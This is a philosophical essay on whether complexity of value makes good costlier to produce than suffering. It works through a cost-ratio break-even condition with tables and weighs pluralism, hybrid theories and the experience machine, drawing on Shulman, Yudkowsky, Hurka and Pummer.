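# Complexity of value and the cost of optimizing for good versus suffering

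## Optimized good, optimized bad and what each costs

Complexity of value is the thesis that no simple property, or short list of them, captures everything worth wanting. It is mainly a claim about what is good, but it may also bear on how much energy it takes to produce good. If the best things are complex combinations of knowledge, friendship and achievement, while the worst thing is plain agony, then each unit of energy a civilization spends on producing good might add much less value than a unit spent on producing suffering would subtract. This possibility matters most for longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future carry great moral weight. A future in which people devote far more energy to good than to bad could still be worse than no future at all.

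### What is good in itself

People go to the dentist to keep their teeth healthy, and they want healthy teeth because toothache hurts and eating is pleasant. We can keep asking what is good about each of these things, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), the chain has to end at something whose goodness does not come from anything else. That thing has intrinsic value. The visit to the dentist has extrinsic value, which comes from what the visit leads to.

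Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. It differs from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* notes that Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, held both views. When two old friends spend an evening talking, a hedonist thinks the only thing good in itself about the evening is their enjoyment. On this view, nothing of value would be lost if each had instead stayed home and taken a pill that gave exactly the same enjoyment, with the same effects on the days after.

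Pluralism is the view that several things besides pleasure, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good in themselves. A pluralist agrees that the enjoyment was good but thinks that the pill leaves out the friendship, and perhaps whatever the two learned from each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on the question side with the pluralist. William Frankena drew up one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. G. E. Moore, writing early in the twentieth century, proposed testing such lists by imagining a thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. Moore thought that hedonism failed because it implies that a world of pleasure alone, with no knowledge, love or enjoyment of beauty,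 is better than a world that has all of these and very slightly less pleasure, which he found absurd. A hedonist can accept this implication and distrust the intuition that it is absurd.

Complexity of value is a stronger claim than pluralism. Someone who thinks that pleasure and true belief are the only two goods, and that more of each is always better, is a pluralist whose values fit into one sentence. The complexity thesis says that no sentence like that can capture everything that matters. For example, a good friendship involves loyalty, but not to the point of covering up a crime, and honesty, but not about everything or at every moment, and each qualification seems to require another.

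In *Complexity of value*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that for an AI to do the right thing without further human advice, its goals would have to contain a large amount of data that no clever principle could compress. He imagines designers who want an AI to produce "worthwhile happiness". It first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more correction a human in a simulated world. The designers then explain that they want relationships with real people, so they must also specify what makes a relationship good. None of their answers could be worked out from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky also argues that value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it if the missing bytes held, say,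 the requirement that somebody be conscious.

All of this concerns how long a description of the good would have to be. Showing that things with longer descriptions also take more energy to make would require a separate argument.

### Why the yield of a unit of energy matters

The Sun puts out orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems use even less. Shulman (2012) starts from this point, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, estimate that a civilization starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

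How much value a civilization creates depends on how it uses its resources as well as how many it has. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of cost is probably fat-tailed across the possible uses of resources, which means that a few uses yield far more than nearly all the others. They mention a preliminary survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence about minds nobody has built. Their more general argument is stronger. There are astronomically many things one could do with a galaxy, and it would be surprising if most of them came anywhere near the best.

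Shulman supposes that conscious software runs on "computronium", or mature computing hardware, and names two extremes. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is the equivalent for pain. He argues that if a civilization spread through the galaxy and spent more than a trivial part of its resources on either, human and animal life would be negligible in a hedonist's total of pleasure and pain, and computing done for other purposes would be nearly negligible.

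Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reach a similar conclusion using a broader notion of welfare that includes complex values and satisfied preferences as well as pleasure. Future agents may create large numbers of digital minds as tools, to carry out tasks or serve in experiments. Those minds might be happy or miserable, but only as a by-product of being designed to do a job. Minds designed for extreme bliss or agony would presumably produce much more happiness or suffering per unit of resources. Agents could create such minds for altruistic, sadistic or strategic reasons (to make a threat, for instance).

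Even if optimized minds receive only a small share of resources, they could account for most of the total value or disvalue. Suppose, for illustration, that they yield a million times as much value or disvalue per unit of resources as by-products do, and that they receive one unit in 10,000. They would then outweigh everything else by about 100 to 1. This conclusion depends on the multiplier, which nobody has measured. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the same share, the by-products would outweigh the optimized minds by 10 to 1. But the multiplier could well be enormous, because deliberate design can produce things that chance almost never does. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, uses powered flight as an example. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet such machines are everywhere because people set out to build them.

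It is plausible, but not established, that deliberate optimization dominates the value of the future. A commenter under Shulman's post, writing as Hedonic Treader, predicted that a loosely coordinated civilization would make little hedonium or dolorium, because Darwinian competition favors agents that reproduce over agents that spend their resources on bliss. The commenter also thought that the amounts of the two would rise and fall together, because threatening to make dolorium works only where somebody powerful cares about suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect concern for others to survive such competition to a considerable degree. But they concede that agents with no interest in welfare would make few optimized minds, and that side-effects could be devastating where the powerful are indifferent. They list the relative scale of intended effects and side-effects as an open question.

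### H, D and the scale they share

Shulman used H for the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule or per computation, and D for the pain that dolorium yields on the same measure. He expected the two to be equal by default, by symmetry. His definitions suit a hedonist, but the idea of a yield doesn't depend on hedonism. The EA Forum wiki's *Hedonium* gives a broader term, "utilitronium", which can stand for whatever a given theory treats as the ultimate bearer of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the reasoning for extending the idea this way. If each region of space and time contributes separately to the total, then some arrangement of resources yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future consists of as many copies of it as will fit. They leave open whether that arrangement is a planet with a long history or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar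 cube.

Let H be the value, by the evaluator's own standard, of a unit of resources used as efficiently as possible for good, and let D be the disvalue, by the same standard, of a unit used as efficiently as possible for bad. The cost ratio, D divided by H, is the number of units used for good that it takes to offset one unit used for bad.

The phrase "unit of resources" is deliberately broader than "joule". In a reply to Shulman, Simon Knutsson objected that yield per joule leaves out the cost and difficulty of making the hardware and software, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make than hardware for pleasure. The broader unit includes at least the resources needed to make each copy. A civilization would need to design the hardware and software only once, so the resources used for design would matter less as the number of copies grew.

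Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value through gambles, and the same method can be used to compare agony with friendship. Suppose an empty universe has zero value, and an evaluator is offered a gamble with probability q of one unit of resources used as badly as possible (disvalue D) and probability 1 − q of one unit used as well as possible (value H). If she judges the gamble exactly as good as nothing, then (1 − q) × H = q × D, so D/H equals (1 − q)/q. For someone who is indifferent at even odds, D/H is 1. Someone whose D/H is 100 is indifferent only when the chance of the bad outcome is 1 in 101. If she would refuse the gamble at any odds, because she thinks no amount of good makes up for such agony, no finite ratio describes her view.

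An evaluator can arrive at a high cost ratio in two different ways. A hedonist might believe that pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce but count pain ten times as heavily. Her cost ratio is 10, and her view is suffering-focused, meaning that it gives preventing suffering more moral weight than creating happiness or other goods. A pluralist might give pain no extra weight but value goods that take ten times as much energy to produce. His cost ratio is also 10, but only his is due to complexity of value. Shulman wanted to separate the physical question of yield from the moral question of weight. The same separation is worth attempting for pluralism, though it is less clean there because we have no neutral way to measure an hour of friendship against an hour of pain.

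### The break-even condition

If by-products are small enough to ignore, and value is proportional to resources, the value of a future comes down to one line:

net value = (resources for good × H) − (resources for bad × D)

Dividing by H, and then by the resources for bad, gives the condition for a positive total:

resources for good / resources for bad > D / H

The left-hand side is the resource ratio, which is the resources deliberately used for good divided by those deliberately used for bad. The total is positive only if this ratio exceeds the cost ratio. Energy used for anything else does not affect the comparison.

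Take a resource ratio of 40, a figure that Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume in one of their estimates, and a cost ratio of 100, picked only for illustration. For every unit of resources that goes to bad, 40 go to good. Count in multiples of H, so that each unit for good adds 1 and each unit for bad takes away 100. The total is 40 minus 100, or minus 60. A civilization that put almost 98% of its deliberate effort into good would have made a future worse than nothing. Other cost ratios give other totals:

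| Cost ratio (D/H) | Total at a resource ratio of 40, per unit used for bad | Share of deliberately used resources that must go to good to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +39 | 50% |
| 10 | +30 | 90.9% |
| 40 | 0 | 97.6% |
| 100 | −60 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | −960 | 99.9% |

Since nobody knows how the future will go, the formula has to use expected quantities, as Shulman's version does. The relevant ratio is the expected resources for good divided by the expected resources for bad, not the average of the ratios in each possible future. Suppose that the cost ratio is 100 and two futures are equally likely. One uses 1,000 units for good and 1 for bad, and the other uses 10 for good and 10 for bad. The expected resources are 505 for good and 5.5 for bad, a ratio of about 92, which is below the cost ratio. The futures are worth plus 900 and minus 990, so the expected value is minus 45. Averaging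 the two resource ratios, 1,000 and 1, would give about 500 and wrongly suggest that the expected value is positive.

Complexity of value enters the formula through H. If the good is intricate and takes many resources to produce, while agony stays simple and takes few, H falls, D does not, and the cost ratio rises. Against a resource ratio of 40, a cost ratio of 2 or 3 would take little off the total, while one in the hundreds would make it heavily negative. The question is whether complexity of value pushes the cost ratio above 1, and if so, by how much.

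## The argument, premise by premise

*Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* (Chi, 2024), an EA Forum post, argues that good takes more resources to produce than bad because value is complex. Chi addresses people who see no special reason to focus on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) because they think the best things are roughly as good as the worst things are bad. Many of them also think that the most valuable things combine meaning, friendship, love, child-rearing and beauty, and would not count a universe full of rats on heroin as a great success. Yet they often think of the worst suffering as something simple, such as extreme pain. Chi finds it very plausible that, if they are right about both, complex goods are much less energy-efficient than suffering, so the worst futures could be much worse than the best futures are good. Chi also gives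 arguments from moral uncertainty and frustrated preferences that do not depend on complexity.

One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay on extinction risk makes the same case at more length. Optimists about the far future often argue that people will use powerful technology to pursue what they value, and that few will pursue what they consider bad. The critic replies that, other things equal, a complex goal is harder to achieve than a simple one such as happiness, and might take many orders of magnitude more resources. Someone who values only complex goods but still opposes simple suffering would then judge most imperfect futures worse than nothing, because they would contain a lot of suffering and little that this person values. The critic allows that the future's expected value could still be positive if the rare ideal futures were good enough.

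Chi and the critic both rely on roughly this reasoning:

1. Great value requires complex goods.
2. Great disvalue requires only simple suffering.
3. Complex goods cost more resources per unit of value than simple suffering costs per unit of disvalue.
4. Therefore D is greater than H.
5. Therefore good needs more than an equal share of resources to break even.

### What each step claims

The first premise is that the best things are conjunctive goods, which need many components together and lose most of their value if one is missing. Lukas Gloor's example, in a comment under Chi's post, is a world where everyone lives a varied and happy life in a private simulation, but the other characters are programs that exist only to respond to the person inside and have fake memories of their time off screen. Gloor thinks this would be better than rats on heroin, but that many people would still not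 consider it ideal, because they want to deal with real minds that make their own choices.

The second premise allows for complex bads. The commenter calebp objected that every complex good seems to have an equally complex opposite, such as hostility for friendship and hate for love. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, agreed that such bads exist but replied that almost everyone thinks extreme suffering can be extremely bad, while people agree much less about any equally simple good. He pointed out that many people would discount a man's joy at being loved if his partner were only pretending, but would hardly discount agony because it rested on a false belief.

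This reply seems right to me as far as the logic goes.

A civilization trying to maximize disvalue could ignore hostility and produce pain. If producing disvalue through hostility took fewer resources, D would be even higher. The critic adds that further kinds of bad only create more ways for a future to go wrong, and cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka's comparison of a world of mindless pleasure with a world of physical pain. People who think the worst suffering is complex reject the premise, and Chi excludes them from the argument.

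Chi supports the third premise by saying that people commonly define complexity as computational complexity, which "translates directly to energy-efficiency." But a goal with a long description does not have to take much computation to carry out. Gloor gives a more physical reason. If people want to deal with real minds that have real memories, a utopia presumably can't pack its minds as tightly as a dystopia can. In a dystopia, it matters less whether suffering is repetitive or the sufferer is alone in a simulation, and repetition and isolation might even make the suffering worse.

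The premise compares the resources needed per unit of value, not per life. A complex life might take 1,000 times the resources of a moment of agony, but if it were also worth 5,000 times as much as the agony is bad, good would take fewer resources per unit of value. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* suspected that complex goods contain more value than simple goods or simple bads, mostly because joy, satisfaction and optimism had lasted longer in the reader's own life. Another replied that even if this is true today, an optimizer of complex value might still produce less than an optimizer of simple disvalue. The reply is correct, since we can learn little from a human life about what either optimizer could build. But this also means we can't establish the third premise by listing how many things a good life needs.

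If the three premises hold, and the first is read in a particular way, it follows that D exceeds H. With a cost ratio of 20, a civilization that used all its resources for bad would create 20 times as much disvalue as the value it could create by using them all for good. This does not depend on which outcome is more likely. When a commenter, River, objected that expected happiness and expected suffering matter, rather than the best happiness and the worst suffering, Chi agreed that the post was only about the range of possible outcomes. The fifth step does not require a forecast either, because the break-even share depends only on the cost ratio.

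### Weight, probability and cost

Giving suffering more moral weight than happiness also raises the cost ratio, so people easily confuse that view with the complexity argument, but someone can accept either without the other. Knutsson points out that if two utilitarians would trade hedonium against dolorium at different rates, we can't tell from the rates alone whether they disagree about the importance of pain or about the energy needed to produce it. He usually finds it more useful to ask about familiar choices, such as whether to spare one person a day of torture or add a number of pleasant days to the lives of others. Energy doesn't affect that choice, so the answers are better evidence of how much weight someone gives to suffering.

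Separating weight from cost requires units for both good and suffering. Knutsson compares the problem to asking whether a joule could produce more fear or more pride, which means little until somebody explains what a unit of each would be. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists the two kinds of asymmetry separately but thinks that utility has no natural unit. On his view, we could choose different units and describe the fact that suffering takes fewer joules as a difference in weight. Asking an evaluator which gambles she would accept avoids this problem, but it measures only her overall cost ratio, without dividing it into weight and cost.

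When we can separate how heavily someone weighs suffering from how many more resources she thinks good takes to produce, the two factors multiply. If she counts suffering five times as heavily as an equal amount of good, and thinks the good takes 20 times the resources, then on her view offsetting any amount of suffering takes 100 times the resources needed to produce it. New evidence about computing hardware could change her estimate of 20, but not the weight of five she gives to suffering.

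People also confuse the argument with the claim that complex value is easy to miss. A long password is hard to guess, but it takes no more effort to type than a random string of the same length. Similarly, a good future could be a very small target among all possible futures and still take few resources to produce for someone who knows what to aim at. A simple goal can also take a lot of resources to achieve. "Boil the lake" is a short instruction, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of energy.

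A major theme of Yudkowsky's writings is that human values are a hard target to hit. They take so much information to specify that an artificial general intelligence with random goals is very unlikely to pursue them. *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, discusses a related worry under the heading "Eutopia is fragile" and considers value as a product of factors. To see why a product would be fragile, suppose a future is valuable only if ten independent things go right, each with an 80% chance. All ten go right only about 11% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on how much energy a good future takes.

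Several versions of the argument mix how likely value and disvalue are with how many resources they take to produce. Anthis describes a "Complexity Asymmetry" on which disvalue may be simpler than value and therefore both easier to produce and more common. He relates it to the Anna Karenina principle, that any one of many factors can cause a failure. That principle supports the claim that disvalue is more common much better than the claim that it is easier to produce, because someone deliberately producing good is not choosing at random. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz also moves from resources to likelihood, claiming first that complex value takes more resources and then that most futures would contain little of it.

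A similar exchange took place in 2012 in the comments under *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, though it concerned pleasure rather than complex goods. A commenter named Gwern doubted the symmetry between pleasure and pain because far more physical states are deadly than healthy, which is a point about probability. Gwern then turned to resource use, suggesting that pleasure might be a more ordered state than pain, in which case it would take more resources to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to bodily disorder and that he saw no need for artificial minds to copy the link.

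The distinction matters because the two claims affect different sides of the break-even condition. Suppose that people devote 40 units of resources to what they believe is good for every unit that others devote to bad, but that they have only a one in ten chance of aiming at the right thing. If they miss, they produce nothing of value and nothing bad. The expected resources that reach the good are then 4 units. Counting in multiples of H, the expected total depends on the cost ratio as follows:

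| | Cost ratio of 1 | Cost ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People aim at the right thing | 40 − 1 = +39 | 40 − 20 = +20 |
| One in ten chance that they do | 4 − 1 = +3 | 4 − 20 = −16 |

In this example, the total is positive with either problem alone but negative with both. An optimist who shows that future people will know what is good has answered only the problem of probability.

### The cheapest carrier of value

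Since H assumes the most efficient use of resources, it depends on whatever carries the most value per unit of resources, which might not be what the evaluator admires most. The first premise therefore requires complex goods to be necessary for great value, not merely to add to it.

Suppose that agony yields 1 unit of disvalue per unit of resources. A complex life, full of friendship and achievement, is worth 50 units of value and takes 1,000 units of resources, so it yields 0.05 per unit. Simple pleasure takes the same resources to produce as agony. If the evaluator counts it fully, it yields 1 per unit, which is 20 times as much as the complex life. An efficient optimizer would produce simple pleasure, and H and the cost ratio would both be 1. The complex life would still be better than any single moment of pleasure, but the same resources could produce 1,000 units of value as simple pleasure.

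Now suppose that the evaluator counts simple pleasure at one hundredth. It yields 0.01, so the complex life is the better use of resources. H is 0.05 and the cost ratio is 20. Changing only how much simple pleasure counts gives these results:

| How much simple pleasure counts | Yield of simple pleasure | Yield of a complex life | Cheapest carrier | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1 | 0.05 | Simple pleasure | 1 |
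| One half | 0.5 | 0.05 | Simple pleasure | 2 |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 0.05 | Simple pleasure | 10 |
| One hundredth | 0.01 | 0.05 | Complex life | 20 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0.05 | Complex life | 20 |

If s is the fraction at which simple pleasure counts, the cost ratio in this example is the smaller of 1/s and 20. Because simple pleasure is always available as a fallback, someone who counts it at one tenth can't have a cost ratio above 10, even if a complex life costs a billion units.

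It follows that adding goods to a list can never lower H. If a hedonist becomes convinced that friendship is also good in itself, but still counts pleasure as fully as before, she gains a new way to produce value and keeps the old ones. The same is true of a pluralist who values pleasure and true belief and always prefers more of each. H falls when someone also judges that pleasure without the other goods is worth little. Neither pluralism nor the claim that a full description of the good would be very long implies this judgment.

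"Great value" in the first premise is ambiguous for the same reason. A person might believe that no simple life is a great life but that a trillion simple pleasures add up to something great. If value is proportional to resources, small goods do add up, and only their yield matters. The first premise therefore has to mean that simple goods yield little even in enormous numbers.

People who agree that the good is complex can disagree about this. In the LessWrong discussion *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, one participant recalls another's view that the complex parts of value may matter little, so that a simple approach would still capture a "nontrivial amount of value". The cost ratio can't exceed 2 if "nontrivial" means half, but if it means a thousandth, the fallback is worth too little to matter in the example above. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz has the impression that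 many people who accept complexity of value would prefer their present lives, unhappiness included, to the best experiences a machine could give them. People with that preference may well discount simple pleasure heavily.

Discounting simple pleasure is not enough, because an optimizer could also build something between simple pleasure and a full life. Suppose a stripped-down life, with real friends but no achievement or long history, takes 100 units of resources. If its value is 20, it yields 0.2 per unit of resources, and the cost ratio falls from 20 to 5. If removing those parts reduces its value to 1, it yields only 0.01 per unit, and the optimizer has no reason to build it. The argument therefore works only if the goods are conjunctive enough that no selection of their parts provides much value while taking few resources. The more freely an evaluator accepts substitutes, the lower her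 cost ratio will be.

The people who control resources may not use the carrier of value that takes the fewest resources. Suppose an evaluator counts simple pleasure fully, but the people in charge prefer complex lives and devote 40 units of resources to them for every unit that goes to agony. By her standard, they produce 40 × 0.05, or 2 units of value, against 1 unit of disvalue, for a net of plus 1. If they had produced simple pleasure, the net would have been plus 39. Her cost ratio is still 1, and the loss comes from how they chose to use their resources.

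The condition also makes the argument depend on moral weight again. Someone who counts simple pleasure at one hundredth, but counts equally intense pain fully, thinks that the pain matters 100 times as much as the pleasure. She need not have a suffering-focused view, because she may think that friendship and achievement can make up for agony without a similar discount. In the example, making up for each unit of resources used for agony takes 20 units spent on friendship and achievement, or 100 spent on simple pleasure. But she needs a reason to discount simple pleasure and not simple pain. The critic concedes that the argument is less persuasive for anyone who thinks that equally intense simple pleasure and pain cancel out.

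## Whether the good has to be complex

The argument's first premise is that great value requires complex goods. "Complex" has at least four meanings in writing on complexity of value, and the premise supports the argument's conclusion under only one of them.

### Four meanings of "complex"

The most modest claim is that there are many separate goods. Yudkowsky defends it by asking what an extremely powerful agent would do if it cared only about happiness. The agent would make an enormous number of brains and set each one to maximum happiness. It would have no use for freedom, which can look like a mere means to happiness because, in everyday life, giving people a little more freedom often makes them a little happier. Anyone who thinks this outcome leaves something out values something besides happiness, though they might still think it magnificent, just not the best possible.

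Another claim is that the good has no short description. Yudkowsky measures description length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. His main reason to expect that the good has no short description is that most strings of 1,000 bytes don't have a very short one. That is weak evidence, because human values come from evolution and culture, not a random process, and he admits that no single proof rules out every proposed simplification. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) advised AI designers to have their systems learn human values in detail instead of relying on a simple design. That could be good advice whether a good future takes a lot of energy to create or very little.

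The fragility of value is a stronger claim, because it implies that the components of the good are worth little or nothing on their own. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* gives three examples. A mind might have nearly all human values except boredom, and spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. It might want the feelings of discovery, love and helping a friend without caring whether it had discovered, loved or helped anything. Or it might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them. Yudkowsky allows that losing some other components would do less damage. Suffering requires consciousness too, so of these three requirements only novelty and contact with reality could make good more complex than bad.

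The fourth claim is G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities. As Hurka states it in *Value Theory*, a whole need not be worth the sum of what its parts would be worth alone. Suppose an hour of pleasure alone is worth 10, an hour of learning alone is worth 10, and an hour of enjoying what one learns is worth 50. The combination adds 30. We can attribute this 30 to the whole itself, or say that pleasure and learning each become more valuable when they occur together, but Hurka points out that the total is the same either way. Pleasure is still worth 10 for somebody who has only pleasure, so an organic unity supports the first premise only in the extreme case where pleasure alone is worth close to nothing.

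So the argument needs simple pleasure, without the other goods, to be worth little compared with how bad agony is, not just compared with the best things. Yudkowsky compares simple goals only with the best achievable outcome, and suggests that no simple goal may secure even 20% of its value. Suppose that a unit of resources subtracts 1 if used for agony, adds 1 if used for simple pleasure, and adds 10 if used for a complex good. Simple pleasure then captures only a tenth of the possible value, much as Yudkowsky fears, but the cost ratio is one tenth, so good takes far fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept a similar possibility. If their view is right, many futures would be wonderful in absolute terms, yet we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of one of those futures.

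### Bliss on a machine and bliss on a loop

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which stimulates a person's brain to give her the illusion, and therefore the pleasure, of doing whatever she likes. If hedonism is true, a life spent entirely on the machine would be ideal, but Nozick and many others find the idea repellent. Hurka's explanation is that such a life lacks a match between mind and world. A person has knowledge when her beliefs fit the world, and she achieves something when she makes the world fit her goals. On the machine, most of her beliefs about her situation are false and she never carries out any of her plans.

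Some of the reluctance to plug in may come from status quo bias rather than from a view about value. People tend to prefer the situation they are already in, and plugging in would mean giving up their actual lives. We can reverse Nozick's story by telling someone that she has been on the machine all along and asking whether she wants to leave. If she would rather stay with the friends and work she knows, familiarity may explain part of her reluctance to plug in. But her wish to stay wouldn't prove that only pleasure matters, since the same bias would be keeping her there.

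Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, uses Roger Crisp's version of the experience machine, in which two lives feel exactly the same from the inside. One person has real friends, knowledge and successes, while the other has the same experiences in a flawless simulation. Neither has to leave anything behind, so the case better avoids the kind of status quo bias that Felipe De Brigard has discussed. Pummer agrees that the first life intuitively seems better, although he goes on to offer a new argument for hedonism.

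Even in this version, the intuition supports a much weaker claim than the first premise. It suggests that contact with reality adds something, but not how much. An evaluator who put the real life at 100 could put the simulated one at 90 or at 5 and still share the intuition. The simulated life is also far from simple, because it contains everything the person living the real life sees, thinks and feels. Even if we were sure it was worth 90, we wouldn't know whether a mind that felt only bliss would be worth much.

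Repetition is a more direct reason to doubt simple bliss, since a universe that replays one perfect moment for billions of years seems dull. Yudkowsky thinks that humans evolved to need a steady supply of novelty, and that most possible minds would explore only while it was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. He doesn't think this is a reason for us to stop caring about novelty.

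But only somebody watching from outside would notice the dullness. If the mind forgets each replay, it never gets bored, and its ten-billionth moment feels as good as its first. An evaluator who considers the loop nearly worthless might think the moment was worth little even the first time, which has to be true for the argument to work. Or she might think it was very good once but that each repetition adds less. In that case she wants variety, which doesn't have to involve knowledge or friendship. A civilization could produce billions of blissful experiences that differed in color, melody or mood. She would presumably have to apply the same rule to complex goods, since a galaxy full of copies of one admirable life would be repetitive too.

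### Hurka's five goods

Thomas Hurka's 2011 book *The Best Things in Life* has a chapter or more on each of five goods: pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. In his review, Kraut quotes a passage in which Hurka imagines a world that contains only intense mindless pleasures, such as those of eating chocolate. Hurka judges this world only somewhat good, which Kraut considers close to Moore's opinion that pleasure has at most slight value in itself.

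This judgment is more useful than the one about the experience machine, because it concerns how good pleasure is on its own. But it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Kraut calls it a difficult question whether examples so remote from the world we know should play an important role. The judgment also does not settle how much value an enormous number of such pleasures would have in total.

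In Hurka's theory, complexity directly raises the value of knowledge and achievement. Suppose four facts are worth one unit each. According to Kraut's account, knowing a law that explains all four is worth five units, one because it is an item of knowledge and four more for the facts it explains. By the same rule, a theory that explained four such laws would be worth 1 + 4 × 5, or 21 units. Someone who knew the theory, the four laws and the 16 facts would have 21 + 20 + 16, or 57 units of value, compared with 21 if each item counted only for itself. Achievement works the same way, with goals in place of facts. This measure raises the value of a physicist's understanding because of its structure, without changing the value of a simple pleasure such as eating chocolate.

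Kraut doubts that these things are good because of their structure. If someone carefully demolished every building in the world and preserved the materials, for no purpose, the plan would be immensely complex, and Hurka would have to call it quite an achievement. Kraut thinks carrying out a complicated plan with a trivial goal has no value unless it exercises some mental or physical capacity worth having.

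Even friendship might be a less complex good than it appears. Hurka suggests in *Value Theory* that a loving relationship may be a very great good simply because it contains so much of other goods, including intense enjoyment, thorough knowledge of another person's character, pursuing goals beyond oneself, and virtue. If each of these keeps its value when it occurs alone, a civilization with limited resources could produce whichever one required the fewest resources and leave out the friendship.

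### Goods that count only together

Hybrid theories come closest to the view the argument requires. They hold that a person's good combines a subjective state, such as pleasure, with an objective one, such as knowledge. Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty may have no value without pleasure, and that pleasure in many other things may have no value either. On this view, the good consists in having such things and taking pleasure in them. Susan Wolf describes meaning in life as active engagement in worthwhile projects, so neither a passion for something worthless nor a worthwhile job that bores you makes life meaningful. Shelly Kagan explores the view that well-being consists in enjoying objective goods.

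Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, explains why philosophers find hybrid theories attractive. A pluralist who simply adds up separate goods seems to allow that sufficiently intense pleasure could make up for the absence of everything else. On a radical hybrid theory it couldn't, because neither pleasure nor knowledge has any value alone. On a moderate one, each has some value alone and the combination adds more. Asymmetrical theories give independent value to only one of the two. On at least one reading, John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures is an example. Every pleasure has some value and reading poetry without pleasure has none, but enjoying poetry is worth much more than a merely physical pleasure.

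Hurka's main criticism concerns what kind of pleasure belongs in the compound. A man who reads poetry without enjoying it while eating chocolate he enjoys has both poetry and pleasure, but not in the way Parfit had in mind. The man must enjoy the poetry for its own sake, and the poetry must merit that enjoyment. Hurka calls this relation fittingness, and he counts it as an objective property because a pleasure can fit its object whatever anyone feels about the pleasure. He also finds it most plausible that fitting pain can contribute to a compound in the same way. Shame about one's own malice fits the malice, so a hybrid theorist who finds extra value in enjoying poetry should also find some in the combination of malice and shame.

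If Hurka is right, the plain pleasure of eating chocolate is not part of the compound, and a hybrid theorist can say it has no value. But Hurka mentions Brad Hooker's objection that additional physical pleasures surely make an already good life at least a little better. Anyone who agrees has to list plain pleasure as a separate good, and the first premise then depends on how much that pleasure counts. Hurka allows that such pleasures may have little value.

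Hurka is more doubtful that the compound is worth more than the sum of its parts. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for money, would count blades of grass if it paid better, and gets plenty of pleasure from the rest of his life. According to a radical hybrid theory, his golf adds nothing to his life. Hurka thinks his life is significantly better than it would be if he earned the same money counting grass. To test the pleasure separately, Hurka uses the example of Aristotle, who may have enjoyed thinking he knew the laws of motion, although he was wrong about them. Hurka thinks this pleasure would have been significantly good even without the knowledge, because it is virtuous to take pleasure in knowledge. If knowledge and pleasure in knowledge are each worth a lot alone, we can explain most of the loss when one is missing without supposing that the combination had extra value.

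Someone who accepts Hurka's view of Aristotle should reconsider the experience machine. Suppose a woman on the machine takes pleasure in what she reasonably but falsely believes is a friend's happiness. By Hurka's standard, her pleasure is benevolent and significantly good, even though the friend doesn't exist. The machine deprives her of friendship but not of virtue, so a civilization could produce this kind of value without producing any real friends. It couldn't produce it with bare pleasure alone, because this value requires a mind that can form beliefs about other people.

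### A life of nothing but bliss

Many pluralists want to say that no amount of mindless bliss could make a life very good. Pummer's puzzle about lopsided lives, which contain a lot of some goods and very little of others, suggests that this claim is harder to defend than it looks.

Pummer's own example is a life with no pleasure and a lot of pain, but with as much knowledge, friendship and satisfied desire as we like. It seems plausible that there is a limit to how good such a life could be. A pluralist can deny this and say that enough knowledge would make the life as good as we like despite the pain. If she accepts the limit, she might apply it only to lives with at least a certain amount of pain. But then a slight increase in pain could make an arbitrarily large difference, because the same vast amount of knowledge would add value without limit to a life just below the threshold and hardly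 any to a life at it. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. He doubts that making the threshold vague would help, because some leading theories of vagueness still imply a sharp cutoff, even if we can't know where it is or there is no definite fact about where it is.

Her remaining option is to limit how much knowledge and similar goods can contribute to any life. In Pummer's invented figures, raising a life's supply of these goods from 5 units to 200 increases their contribution from 300 to 999, while raising it from 500 to 20 million adds less than 0.01. Pummer finds it implausible that large differences in supply would matter so much in the first case and practically not at all in the second.

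The reverse puzzle concerns a life of pure bliss with no knowledge, friendship or achievement. A pluralist who wants to say that bliss alone could never make a life very good faces the same three options. Pummer mentions a few similar limits, such as one for lives full of irrationality, but doesn't work through this case.

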